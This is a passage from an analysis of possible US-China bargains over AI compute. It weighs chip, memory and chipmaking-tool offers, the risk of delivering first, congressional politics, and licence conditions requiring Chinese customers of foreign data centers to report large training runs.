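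The offers that are safest for the suppliers are the least attractive to a government that wants to stop depending on those suppliers. Chipmaking tools would be the most attractive offer, but China could use them to make far more chips outside any agreement, and the suppliers could not get the tools back if China broke the agreement.

The United States would lose fairly little by letting China have finished chips. If China let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which count as 600,000 H100e, the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese companies may already have would grow by about 21 percent. By the Institute for Progress's estimate of how much time a given amount of compute is worth, the American lead would shrink by about four weeks. A reliable declaration of where China's chips are would be worth that loss. But the US government has already approved sales of H200s without asking for a declaration,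 and the remaining obstacle is on the Chinese side.

Memory might suit a trade better. Huawei is short of it, and each Ascend chip needs several stacks. Going by the foreign stockpile Huawei has been using up, a million stacks would be enough for 100,000 to 200,000 chips. If suppliers delivered the memory in small lots, they could stop as soon as China broke the agreement. They could also compare the stacks delivered with the chips Huawei declared, which would help in counting Chinese-made chips, a hard task. The comparison would become less useful as Chinese memory makers expanded. American politicians would also struggle to defend supplying Huawei, the company they have tried hardest to weaken.

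In any such trade, the side that delivers first takes a risk, because it can't take back the chips or information it has given. If the United States delivers first, China can keep the chips and refuse the inspectors. If China opens its data centers first, the United States can use what it learns to tighten its controls and then send no chips. They could reduce the risk by exchanging small amounts many times, so that neither gains much by cheating once. The trade truce already works a little like this, since the two governments have been extending it by two months at a time.

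Trump may soon be unable to promise China chips. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for stricter controls from January. The MATCH Act on chipmaking tools is already before Congress. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the next Congress or president would honour a deal, and might demand more chips at the start to offset the risk. Kyle Chan considers a grand bargain on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

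A much smaller trade would need no treaty. By 17 February 2027, foreign data centers that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must have licences from the US government. Washington could grant the licences on condition that the Chinese customers report large training runs and test new models for dangerous abilities, and the data centers could cut off any customer that broke the terms. The Chinese government would only have to tolerate the arrangement. It might refuse if it saw the reports as a way for American intelligence to watch its best companies, and it could order those companies to train in China instead.

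Trump made even this less certain in November, when he said that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. Those companies would be natural hosts for monitored Chinese customers, because their records are the easiest for the US government to inspect. The conditions would also cover only rented chips, which provide about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use. A developer that disliked the conditions could move its training to Huawei's chips and accept slower progress.
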